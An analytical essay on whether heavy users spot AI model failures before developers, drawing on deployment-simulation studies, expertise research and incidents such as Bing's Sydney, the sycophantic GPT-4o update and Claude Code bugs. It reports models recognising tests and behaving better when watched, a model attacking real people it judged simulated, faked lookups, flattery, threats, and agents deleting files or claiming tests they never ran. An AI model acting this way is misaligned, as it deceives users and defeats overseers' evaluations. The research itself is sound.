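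OpenAI's researchers have tried to meet that condition by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. In 13 cases, the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a conventional set of difficult prompts.

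Testing still misses very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it at least once is again about 9.5%. But if each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had only one conversation a week, about 90 of them would encounter it every week.

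### What long use can add

A crowd of occasional users lacks personal baselines, meaning each person's own sense of how the model usually handles their work. Suppose a coding assistant's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. Someone who gives it 20 tasks a month will probably see one error or none, before or after the change. Someone who gives it 1,500 tasks a month will see about 60 errors instead of 30, which is too big a difference to put down to chance. Even the heavy user has no useful baseline for the failure that occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000. If it became twice as common, they would see it every 100 days instead of every 200, and nobody would notice that change.

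The behaviour users see may well change even when the model's name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one release than between that release and the next. OpenAI was adjusting the product in the meantime, including the standing instructions it gives the model, so the model itself may not have caused the variation. But most of these misbehaviours occurred in fewer than 100 of every 100,000 replies, far too rarely for anyone to form a sense of their normal rate. The published rates are also per reply, not per user, so they do not show whether heavy users met more misbehaviour per hour than light users.

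Heavy users are also more likely to have very long sessions, and some faults appear only there. A bug in Claude Code in 2026, for instance, affected sessions that people had left idle and then resumed. OpenAI's simulation covers long sessions only partly. The saved conversation can be long, but the new model writes only one reply, so the simulation may miss a problem that builds up as the person and the model respond to each other. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary trials and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, which suggests that the omission matters little for the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked. The result is weaker evidence about kinds that nobody has yet described. Hours of use are only a rough guide to who has long sessions, since someone can ask a chatbot sixty short questions a day without ever having one.

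It is less clear whether heavy users or the wider public are better placed to find failures caused by unusual combinations of settings. A product with only ten on-off settings has 1,024 possible combinations. A large public will use many more of these than any individual, who tends to find one that works and keep using it. But if that combination turns out to have a fault, someone who meets it once is more likely to close the window than investigate, while a heavy user meets it repeatedly and can turn off one setting at a time to find the cause.

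Evaluators' set-ups differ from users' in ways that affect their results. The largest error in OpenAI's forecasts for its GPT-5.4 model concerned what the company calls calculator hacking, in which the model does a sum in its web-browsing tool while behaving as if it had looked something up. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2 after release. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulated environment and the real product. Their main study also left out Codex, business accounts, programs that call the model directly and every conversation with an attached file. The excluded uses presumably include those of many people who use AI all day for work. It is less clear that these people would have spotted calculator hacking, because the answer may look normal on the screen.

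In Toole's terms, knowledge of the task improves a person's reasoning rather than supplying more evidence. The graders in the OpenAI study are models that check each reply against a description of a known misbehaviour. They can catch many invented facts, but will have more trouble with a plausible but wrong pressure reading for one pump, which an engineer who has maintained that pump for years would reject at a glance. She would have this advantage on her first day with the chatbot, however, as would the accountant with the bookkeeping script.

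Users also have a stake in the result. A bookkeeper who misses an error in an invoice will hear about it from the customer, while an evaluator who misses one in a test answer moves on to the next answer. This gives users a reason to check, and some errors come to light without anyone looking for them. The size of the stake doesn't depend on hours of use. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a year, about the dose of a child's medicine, has more at stake than someone who generates marketing copy all day. A stake can also make people less willing to check. Someone who has put their savings into a business plan may not want to learn that the model was wrong to praise it.

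### Models that behave differently in tests

Testing may also miss failures because models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues used separate runs of GPT-5.2 to classify records of that model's conversations as tests or real use. Those runs labeled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from each conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions.

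Models thought about being tested unprompted less often than they could identify a test when asked. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs of one set of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims), and in 0.018% of real conversations. Newer models seem to think about being tested more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

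That figure doesn't show how often the suspicion changed what the model did. Anthropic's investigators examined the same model's internal activity and connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the company's report on the model gave little or no indication of whether those choices made it look better or worse, or by how much.

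Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result agrees with *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, in which Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it.

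However, in OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. This was true of all six models they studied, which faced warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. So a model may fail a test partly because it has misread the purpose. A model may also behave dangerously while treating a real situation as artificial. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that it often reasoned, on invalid grounds,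 that its targets were simulated.

Evaluation awareness is therefore a good reason to doubt that test results carry over to real use, but it doesn't show that real use is always worse. It also doesn't favour heavy users in particular, since someone who opens a chatbot once to plan a holiday gets the same untested behaviour as someone who uses it all day. Heavy users who like to trick the model may even see less of that behaviour, because many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people informally trying out what it could do. Evaluators can also reproduce much of the behaviour seen in real use by replaying real conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real use.

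### When experience produces good judgement

Having more evidence does not help much if people misread it, and long experience sometimes makes people more confident without making them more accurate. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied experienced firefighters who made good decisions very fast, while his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. In 2009 they tried to work out when to trust expert intuition, and they mostly agreed, though they had expected not to. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that reliable intuition requires an environment with regular patterns and a good opportunity to learn them, which takes long practice and prompt, clear feedback.

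Their best example of success is a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers took them through particular cases in detail and identified the signs they were using. Some of these had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and then developed a course to teach new nurses the signs.

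This example supports the weak privilege claim more than the strong one. The nurses had knowledge that they could not put into words and that the textbooks lacked, but other people could learn it through careful interviewing. A developer could question heavy users in the same way, asking them to go through the conversations in which they first felt that something was off, without needing to defer to their judgment.

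When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt strongly that he understood each one and could predict how well he would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt confident in them. He called this the illusion of validity. Similarly, a user's certainty that Claude has changed is very little evidence by itself, even after 3,000 hours of use.

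Kahneman and Klein also describe how inconsistently people judge the same case when they see it twice. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and it was almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinician it imitated, apparently because it applied the clinician's rules the same way every time. Such inconsistency is a problem for personal baselines, which rely on a person judging similar answers by the same standard in March and in June. A user who saves twenty typical tasks and runs them again each month has a much better baseline than one who relies on memory.

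AI systems only partly satisfy the two conditions. Users can become skilled despite the randomness in the systems' answers, just as people become good at poker although the cards are random. Learning is harder when developers change the product, sometimes without announcing it, because a warning sign learned from one version may mean nothing in the next. The feedback users get also varies enormously with the task.

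### What the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans asked whose experience should count in technical decisions. If scientists are not the only people with relevant knowledge, the public should have some part in those decisions, but it is hard to say how large a part. Collins and Evans proposed to settle this by looking at what people can do. They distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough skill to do an activity competently, from interactional expertise, which is enough command of a field's language to discuss it with specialists without being able to do the work.

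They applied this to a case that another sociologist, Brian Wynne, had studied. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government stopped farmers there from selling their sheep. Government scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks because they assumed the soil would soon lock the caesium away, as clay does. But the caesium kept passing from the hills' acid, peaty soil into the grass, and restrictions on some farms lasted until 2012.

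The scientists also ran a trial in which they fenced sheep into plots treated with bentonite, a mineral that absorbs caesium. The farmers warned them that sheep used to the open hill would do badly in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists went ahead and later abandoned the trial for largely the same reason the farmers had given.

On Collins and Evans's account, the farmers were experts without certificates, and the scientists needed their contributory expertise in hill sheep. But a lifetime of keeping sheep does not teach anyone how caesium behaves in peat. The farmers deserved to be heard about the pens because they had experience of penned sheep, not because they were local or because the ban was hurting them. This is why Collins and Evans sometimes argue for more public involvement in a decision and sometimes for less.

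Experience is the best test of expertise, although it does not guarantee competence. According to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the pair's later book, requiring formal credentials excludes experts who have none, and requiring a track record excludes people new to a public debate, like the farmers.

Heavy users are in a similar position to the farmers. They have long experience of their own work and of how a model behaves in it, but no experience of how the company trains the model or runs its servers. So they should be better at detecting the model's failures in that work than at diagnosing them. But their experience can become outdated faster than the farmers' did, because hill sheep behaved much the same in 1986 as in 1956, while a developer may replace a model several times in a year.

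### Predictions for three kinds of failure

Coding errors nearly meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The program crashes or gives the wrong total, often within seconds, and a given assistant tends to repeat its mistakes. Programmers who have used an assistant for a long time should therefore be better at catching its usual errors than equally skilled newcomers, but they should lose some of that advantage whenever the developer replaces the model. They should have no such advantage for errors with late consequences, such as a security hole that nobody exploits for a year. On Collins and Evans's account, programming skill should also matter more than hours with the assistant, because people need that skill to recognise bad code. An evaluator who can program and has the same code should be able to catch up quickly.

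Users get much worse feedback when quality declines slowly, because nobody tells them whether the model has changed or they have come to expect more. Heavy users have the most past use to compare against, so they are likely to report real declines earlier than light users do. But they are also likely to report more declines that never happened, because nothing corrects them when they are wrong. Their reports should be most accurate when the change is sudden and they often repeat the same task. Their explanations should be much less reliable than their complaints, because using a product doesn't give them experience of running one.

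Everyday use is least likely to reveal subtle flattery, because the feedback is misleading as well as slow. A user may take praise for a weak idea as evidence that both the idea and the model are good. Many hours of use should not make users better at detecting flattery, and might make them worse as constant praise comes to seem normal. Knowledge of the subject should help less than it does with code, since people are poor judges of their own work even in fields they know well. A stranger who reads the same conversation should notice more than the person it flatters. (Crude flattery takes no skill to notice.) The user's best hope is feedback from another source, but that may come late and be hard to interpret. A novelist whose chatbot praises every chapter might first suspect a problem when a publisher rejects the book, but the rejection would be ambiguous because publishers also reject good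 books.

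## When have users noticed a failure before the developer did?

On 23 November 2022, a user of Microsoft's support forum complained about a Bing chatbot named "Sidney" and posted a conversation in which it was abusive. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that this was useless and nobody would listen. Microsoft was testing the chatbot, codenamed Sydney, with some Bing users at the time. It launched a new version on 7 February 2023, and within ten days people had published conversations in which that version insulted or threatened them. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns, explaining that very long ones could confuse the model.

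The forum user had seen this kind of behaviour about eleven weeks before the launch. They didn't need long experience with the chatbot to notice it, only one hostile conversation. They may not have found the same fault, because Microsoft said the earlier trials had used older models. Still, the post would have given anyone at the company who read it a good reason to test the new version for hostility.

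Later cases have better records, because the developers published accounts of what their own tests showed.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 began with a change in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

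Thumbs ratings are useful in training because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also press thumbs up for answers that agree with them. Giving the ratings more weight can therefore reward flattery without anyone intending it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

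The real update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline evaluations generally looked good before launch, and the few users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The only warning came from the "vibe checks", in which some staff experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were more concerned about its tone and style, and they had not been asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version despite their unease because the evaluation and A/B test results were good.

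OpenAI started releasing an update to ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It did not announce the change in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. Over the weekend, users posted examples of ChatGPT lavishly praising bad ideas, and on Sunday its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly conceded that the model had become too sycophantic. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

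The public noticed the problem before OpenAI acknowledged it, but the first people known to have sensed it were evaluators. They worked much as everyday users do, having long, open-ended conversations with the model and relying on their sense of how it normally behaves. As users often do, they noticed that something seemed wrong without identifying the cause.

Users also helped cause the failure. OpenAI used their thumbs-up ratings in training, and it decided to launch because the A/B group approved. The company did not publish how many hours any of these users spent with ChatGPT, so we cannot tell from this episode whether heavy users were more likely to complain than to press thumbs up.

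One likely reason for the difference between the A/B group and the public is that the A/B group judged answers one at a time, and in private. An answer that calls your business plan brilliant may simply seem perceptive. When people post their conversations and find that everyone's plan is brilliant, the praise looks very different. The later complainers were also reading flattery addressed to somebody else. (Experiments on how people judge sycophantic models belong to a later part of the subject.)

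The episode also suggests that people may prefer a faulty model in a blind comparison if the fault is pleasant. In such a comparison, people judge two versions of a model without knowing which is which, which keeps them from seeing a decline only because they expect one. The A/B test was fairly close to blind, since OpenAI had not announced the update, and the faulty version did well.

### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

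In August 2025, Claude users began to report that its answers had become worse or less consistent. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the start of one bug to 5 August. The bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and got worse from 29 August until Anthropic fixed it on 4 September. Another bug affected Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic opened an incident in early September, about a month after the first bug began. On 9 September it announced the two fixes and said it was still looking into complaints about another model, Opus 4.1. It had found a third bug by the time it published a full postmortem on 17 September.

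According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the first bug sent requests to the wrong type of server and, at its worst on 31 August, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. The bug affected fewer than 4 in every million requests made through Google's cloud service, so a programmer who used Claude all day through Google would almost certainly have noticed nothing and could have sincerely dismissed other users' complaints.

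Anthropic's tests did not pick up the decline. In *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that this was partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that scores only the final result gives full marks to a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it. The user still has to deal with the mistake, and may give up before the model corrects it.

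Anthropic's privacy rules were the other obstacle. They restrict when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that nobody has submitted as feedback. The rules protect people who discuss their health or their employer's secrets with Claude, but they also meant that engineers often could not examine the conversations that had gone wrong. Users who complained on social media without submitting the conversation alerted Anthropic to a possible problem but gave it little to investigate. The company credited "detailed community reports" with helping it isolate the first two bugs.

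Users were therefore right that quality had dropped, and at least some of their reports were specific enough to help with the diagnosis. A popular explanation was that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power. The company denied this, saying it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders could not check that statement, but the bugs were real and explain the symptoms without any secret policy. Anthropic published nothing about how much the people who complained used Claude.

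### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Six months later, something similar happened to Claude Code, with a longer delay. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March 2026 and published its explanation on 23 April. It had found three unrelated causes that affected different people at different times.

| Change | In force | What users experienced | What the company's tests showed |
|---|---|---|---|
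| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Quicker but less intelligent work | Slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which Anthropic accepted |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | Nothing at first |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Nothing in weeks of testing, then a 3% drop on one test in a wider set |

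Before Anthropic lowered the model's reasoning effort, which controls how long it thinks before it acts, the company had measured the resulting loss of intelligence, so users did not really notice something the developer had missed. Anthropic accepted the loss because other users had complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, but it misjudged how much people would mind. It displayed the setting more prominently so that users could raise it again, but most left it at medium. One programmer on Hacker News had not known about the change until the quality of the work "nosedived", and estimated that putting it right took a day.

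The deletion bug is a better example of a fault that only users saw. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the model can later see why it made each change. Anthropic wanted to clear the old reasoning once after a session had been idle for over an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. A coding mistake made the program clear it again at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest piece. The model kept working but had less and less information about why it had chosen its approach.

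This bug appears when someone takes a break in the middle of a job, for example to have lunch, so a tester who gives the model a task and waits for the result never triggers it. Anthropic's employees use Claude Code in their own work and presumably take such breaks too, but two unrelated experiments made the bug harder for them to find. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. The faulty code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automatic test. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

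The bug probably also explains a separate complaint from some users, that they were reaching their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic thinks this happened because deleting the reasoning also stopped the program from reusing work it had already done. However, VentureBeat reports that on 26 March, the day the bug appeared, Anthropic announced that people would reach their limits faster during busy hours on weekdays. The company expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would not have reached before. A user who reached a limit that week could have been affected by the bug, the new policy or both, and had no way to tell which.

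The instruction to keep messages short is the weakest evidence that users noticed a failure first. It limited the model to 25 words between actions and, in most cases, 100 at the end. It was in force for only four days, when people were already complaining about other problems. Anthropic found the harm by removing lines from the model's instructions one at a time and running a broader set of tests, though it might not have done this testing without the complaints.

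Anthropic's early public replies made the delay worse. According to Nolan, the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some customers said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic said that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It also thanked the people who had submitted sessions or posted reproducible examples, and said they had ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems.

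### What Laurenzo's analysis got right and wrong

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, posted the most detailed complaint on the software site GitHub on 2 April. It was based on the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, containing 234,760 actions by the model. The logs may not have been Laurenzo's own, since *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a copy of the analysis, opens with a note that Claude produced it "based on my extensive data".

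The logs, whoever they belonged to, show very heavy use, and this is one of the few cases where use was measured. In March 2026 the user typed 5,701 prompts, or about 200 on each working day, and sometimes had dozens of sessions running at once. The logs also recorded how the model used to behave. The analysis's author later said that Claude Code deletes old logs after a few weeks by default, so most people who complained had only their memories to compare with.

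The main finding was that the model read 6.6 files for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The user also had to interrupt it 0.9 times per 1,000 actions in the early period, 5.9 times in March and 11.4 times at the end of the month. These are sensible measures, and they fit the complaint that Claude had started to rush.

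Some of the other figures are much weaker. The user wrote a small program to detect when the model tried to stop early or avoid responsibility for an error. It triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote it in response to that behaviour, adding each phrase after a particular incident, so the earlier count may be zero only because nobody was counting yet. The early period also contains far fewer edits, about 1,200 compared with about 15,000 in the later one, working back from the percentages.

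During early March, Claude Code stopped showing users the model's reasoning. According to the analysis, this change caused the decline and "correlates precisely" with it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News that the change only hid the reasoning and did not reduce it. The hidden reasoning was also missing from the logs on the user's computer, so Claude's analysis of those logs might have treated the gap as a lack of reasoning.

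This objection was fair, but it did not refute the analysis, because the logs still held a coded signature for each piece of reasoning. In 7,146 cases where both were present, the length of the signature and the length of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.97. Based on the signatures, the estimated length of a typical piece had fallen from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February, before Anthropic began hiding any reasoning. Cherny accepted that two changes could have had this effect. On 9 February Anthropic had started letting the model decide how long to think, and in early March it had lowered the default effort.

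Anthropic's later explanation fits the symptoms in the analysis better than it fits the dates. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the reported symptoms "align closely with the three causes", and forgetting, rushing and giving up early would be expected from less reasoning. But the logs end on 1 April, two weeks before the instruction to keep messages short, and they overlap with the deletion bug for only a week. The number of files read per edit had already fallen from 6.6 to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the earliest of the three causes. It eventually reached 2.0, so about four-fifths of the drop happened before any of those causes could have contributed.

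The change of 9 February fits the timing much better. But the user who wrote the analysis said on Hacker News that the problem persisted with that feature turned off and the effort set to maximum. If so, neither of Cherny's explanations fully explains what this user saw. A change in the user's work may also have played a part. In February the user ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a project, and in March five to ten or more across ten projects. That expansion came too late to explain the drop in mid-February but could explain some of the extra interruptions, since one person was now supervising many more sessions. The cause of the February drop is still unknown.

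The author had a different theory, that Anthropic was varying the amount of reasoning with the load on its servers and running at about a tenth of the former depth. The analysis does not support that figure, since its estimate for late March, about 600 characters, is 27% of the starting level. It also found about 18% less reasoning outside American office hours, contrary to the popular belief that Claude worked better then. It still treated the new variation between hours as evidence of rationing, but that variation depends heavily on the 1 a.m. figure, which comes from 13 pieces of reasoning. The analysis also contains plain errors, such as listing 5 p.m. as the worst hour, at 423 characters, when 7 p.m. was lower, at 373.

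Three weeks before Anthropic's public explanation, a user with this much experience and such good records could show that the model's behaviour had changed in their own work. The user's account of the cause was partly wrong, and their evidence could not settle the rest.

### Smaller discoveries

Users have sometimes identified exactly what changed in a product. VentureBeat describes a GitHub user who examined nearly 120,000 requests from two computers and concluded that, in early March 2026, Claude Code had started storing processed text for five minutes instead of an hour. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that the company had made such a change on 6 March. He disputed the user's claim that it made the product more expensive, because storing text for an hour costs more at the start and saves money only if the text is reused enough. Whether the change did any harm therefore depended on how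 people used the product.

InfoQ mentions two more reports that followed the April postmortem. One user found the instruction about short messages still in place after Anthropic had announced its removal, and wrote a program to counteract it. The user saw an improvement, which InfoQ takes as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression of their own fix is weak evidence, and the program also counteracted other habits of the model. Other users noticed that Claude Code was handing parts of their work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. They could see this only in the detailed logs. One of them pointed out that a person watching the screen will notice a drop in quality and correct it, whereas in an automated process nobody may notice until several steps later. Some of the heaviest use of AI is automated in this way, so those users have very little chance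 to notice failures.

Users and staff can also contribute different parts of a discovery. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. One of its safety researchers had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers and asked colleagues to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate again until GPT-5.4, when both users and staff noticed a bigger increase. The users' complaint prompted the first search, an employee who had seen the words in the model's answers identified what to look for, and the company used its data to measure the increase.

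### Complaints that were wrong, or that nobody settled

In the best-known dispute about a supposed decline, many users said in the summer of 2023 that GPT-4 had got worse. Peter Welinder, then a vice president at OpenAI, denied it and offered a version of the habituation argument, that people were starting to notice old faults because they used the model more heavily.

Days later, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou released *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took these results as proof that the users had been right.

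Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the tests did not show a loss of ability. The first test used only prime numbers, so a model that could not do the mathematics would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and 0% if it always answered "not prime". When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version had mostly been guessing "prime" and the June version "not prime". In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as it stood, but the original researchers had not checked whether the code was correct without them.

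Chen and colleagues later added non-prime numbers and still found a decline, from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. This showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, which Narayanan and Kapoor had never denied. They pointed out that a change in behaviour can ruin a method a user has spent months perfecting, even if the model is as capable as before. To that user, the change would feel like a decline. None of this work measured how much anyone used GPT-4, so it could not test Welinder's theory.

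Some complaints about Claude in 2026 involved a similar mistake. On 12 April, a group called BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its test of invented facts, and from second place to tenth. The software researcher Paul Calcraft noticed that the earlier result came from six tasks and the later one from thirty. On the six tasks that both runs shared, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference came from a single answer. VentureBeat, which reported this, also describes a widely shared post that called Claude 67% "dumber". That figure matches the estimated fall in the length of Claude's reasoning in the analysis Laurenzo posted, but reasoning length is not a measure of intelligence.

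Claude Code did have faults at this time. The people who shared the BridgeMind result were right that something was wrong, but their evidence was bad, so it is hard to count them as either right or wrong. Some of the figures in the press were just as weak. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode as evidence of a decline, but the tests found security flaws in 52% of tasks with the newest Claude model, 51% with an older one and 50% with a cheaper one. These figures compare different models and barely differ. She also reports that the head of another security company, TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That would be strong evidence if the team's method were sound, but the figure alone doesn't show whether it was.

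The Codex complaints of October 2025 remain ambiguous. OpenAI found real but small faults, and Tibo reports that the team ruled out several larger explanations after tests showed no harm from two months of changes to the model's instructions, the web search feature, or successive versions of the program. The team also noticed that users' set-ups had become more complicated because people were connecting more outside tools, and its tests suggested that simpler set-ups worked better. Some users may therefore have caused the decline they reported. Heavy users seem especially prone to this, since they have the most reason to add tools.

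Many complaints are never confirmed or ruled out. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a 2026 discussion on OpenAI's forum, several people agreed that the model had got worse, and one had gone back to older versions for difficult work. A reply asked them to reproduce the problem in a new session and send in the session's ID. One participant later said they could not tell whether anything had been fixed, although the model now seemed to be catching errors. The model may have had a real fault, or the users may have had bad luck or harder tasks.

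Rerunning saved tasks could settle some of these questions. A programmer in the Hacker News discussion did this by accident when a team abandoned a feature and restarted it two weeks later, and found Claude's second attempt drastically worse. But this is one comparison by someone who already knew about the complaints, and the model's answers vary between attempts. A convincing test would need many saved tasks, several attempts at each, and a judge who did not know which answers were new.

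### Why the confirmed cases are easier to find

Complaints that turn out to be right get postmortems and press coverage, and people remember them. The rest are mostly forgotten, because developers seldom publish investigations that find nothing. Any list of past cases, including the one above, therefore over-represents complaints that were right.

Published cases can greatly overstate how often users are right. Suppose that users complain of a decline on 50 occasions, and that 10 of those complaints are caused by a real fault. The developers publicly confirm 8 of the 10, and somebody publishes a refutation of 4 of the other 40. A person who later searches for examples will find 12, and users were right in two-thirds of them, compared with one-fifth of all 50. These numbers are invented, and nobody has collected the real ones.

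The bias can also work against users, because an unconfirmed complaint may be correct, as the Claude Code affair shows. On 11 April 2026, a day after Anthropic fixed the deletion bug, an employee said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims in circulation. VentureBeat, writing around then, accurately called the accusations of deliberate throttling unproven. A list of confirmed complaints compiled that week would have left out Claude Code.

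The order of events is also weaker evidence than it seems. Some people complain about every popular model every month, so almost any fault that a developer discovers will have complaints before it. Complaints are stronger evidence when their content matches the fault. Users said that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic found a bug that deleted its reasoning. Nobody could have predicted that match from general disappointment, since the claim that Claude was simply "worse" would have fitted any fault.

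The Decoder concludes from the Claude Code case that apparent declines in a model often come from changes in the software or servers around it. This is true of most of the confirmed cases, with GPT-4o as the main exception. But software faults are also the easiest to confirm, because an engineer can point to the line of code and the date. Complaints about a gradual change in a model's manner may go unconfirmed more often just because there is no such definite evidence.

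The list of failures that users noticed first also leaves out those that tests caught before release, which users never encountered. Developers do not publish a full count of those failures, so the list cannot show whether users or evaluators find more.

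## What do large collections of user-reported incidents show?

Postmortems and press stories mostly preserve the complaints that turned out to be right. A researcher could avoid this bias by collecting all public user complaints, confirmed or not, and judging them by the same standard. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London tried this for one family of failures, with funding from AISI.

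They looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for what they call scheming-related behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using other software) is misaligned in this sense if it deletes files its user told it to keep, and covert if it claims to have run a test that it never ran.

Laboratory experiments had already produced such behaviour, but critics objected that the set-ups were artificial and that models might realise they were being tested. Posts by users who encountered the behaviour during ordinary work mostly avoid both objections.

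### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search covered posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. It picked up a post if the text mentioned AI and contained a word that suggested scheming or expressed shock or fear. The post also had to include an image or a link to a shared conversation, because the researchers wanted to see what the AI had done and not just read about it.

A cheap language model then removed clearly irrelevant posts. It was instructed to keep anything doubtful, so the remaining posts, which the paper calls "reports", included many weak ones.

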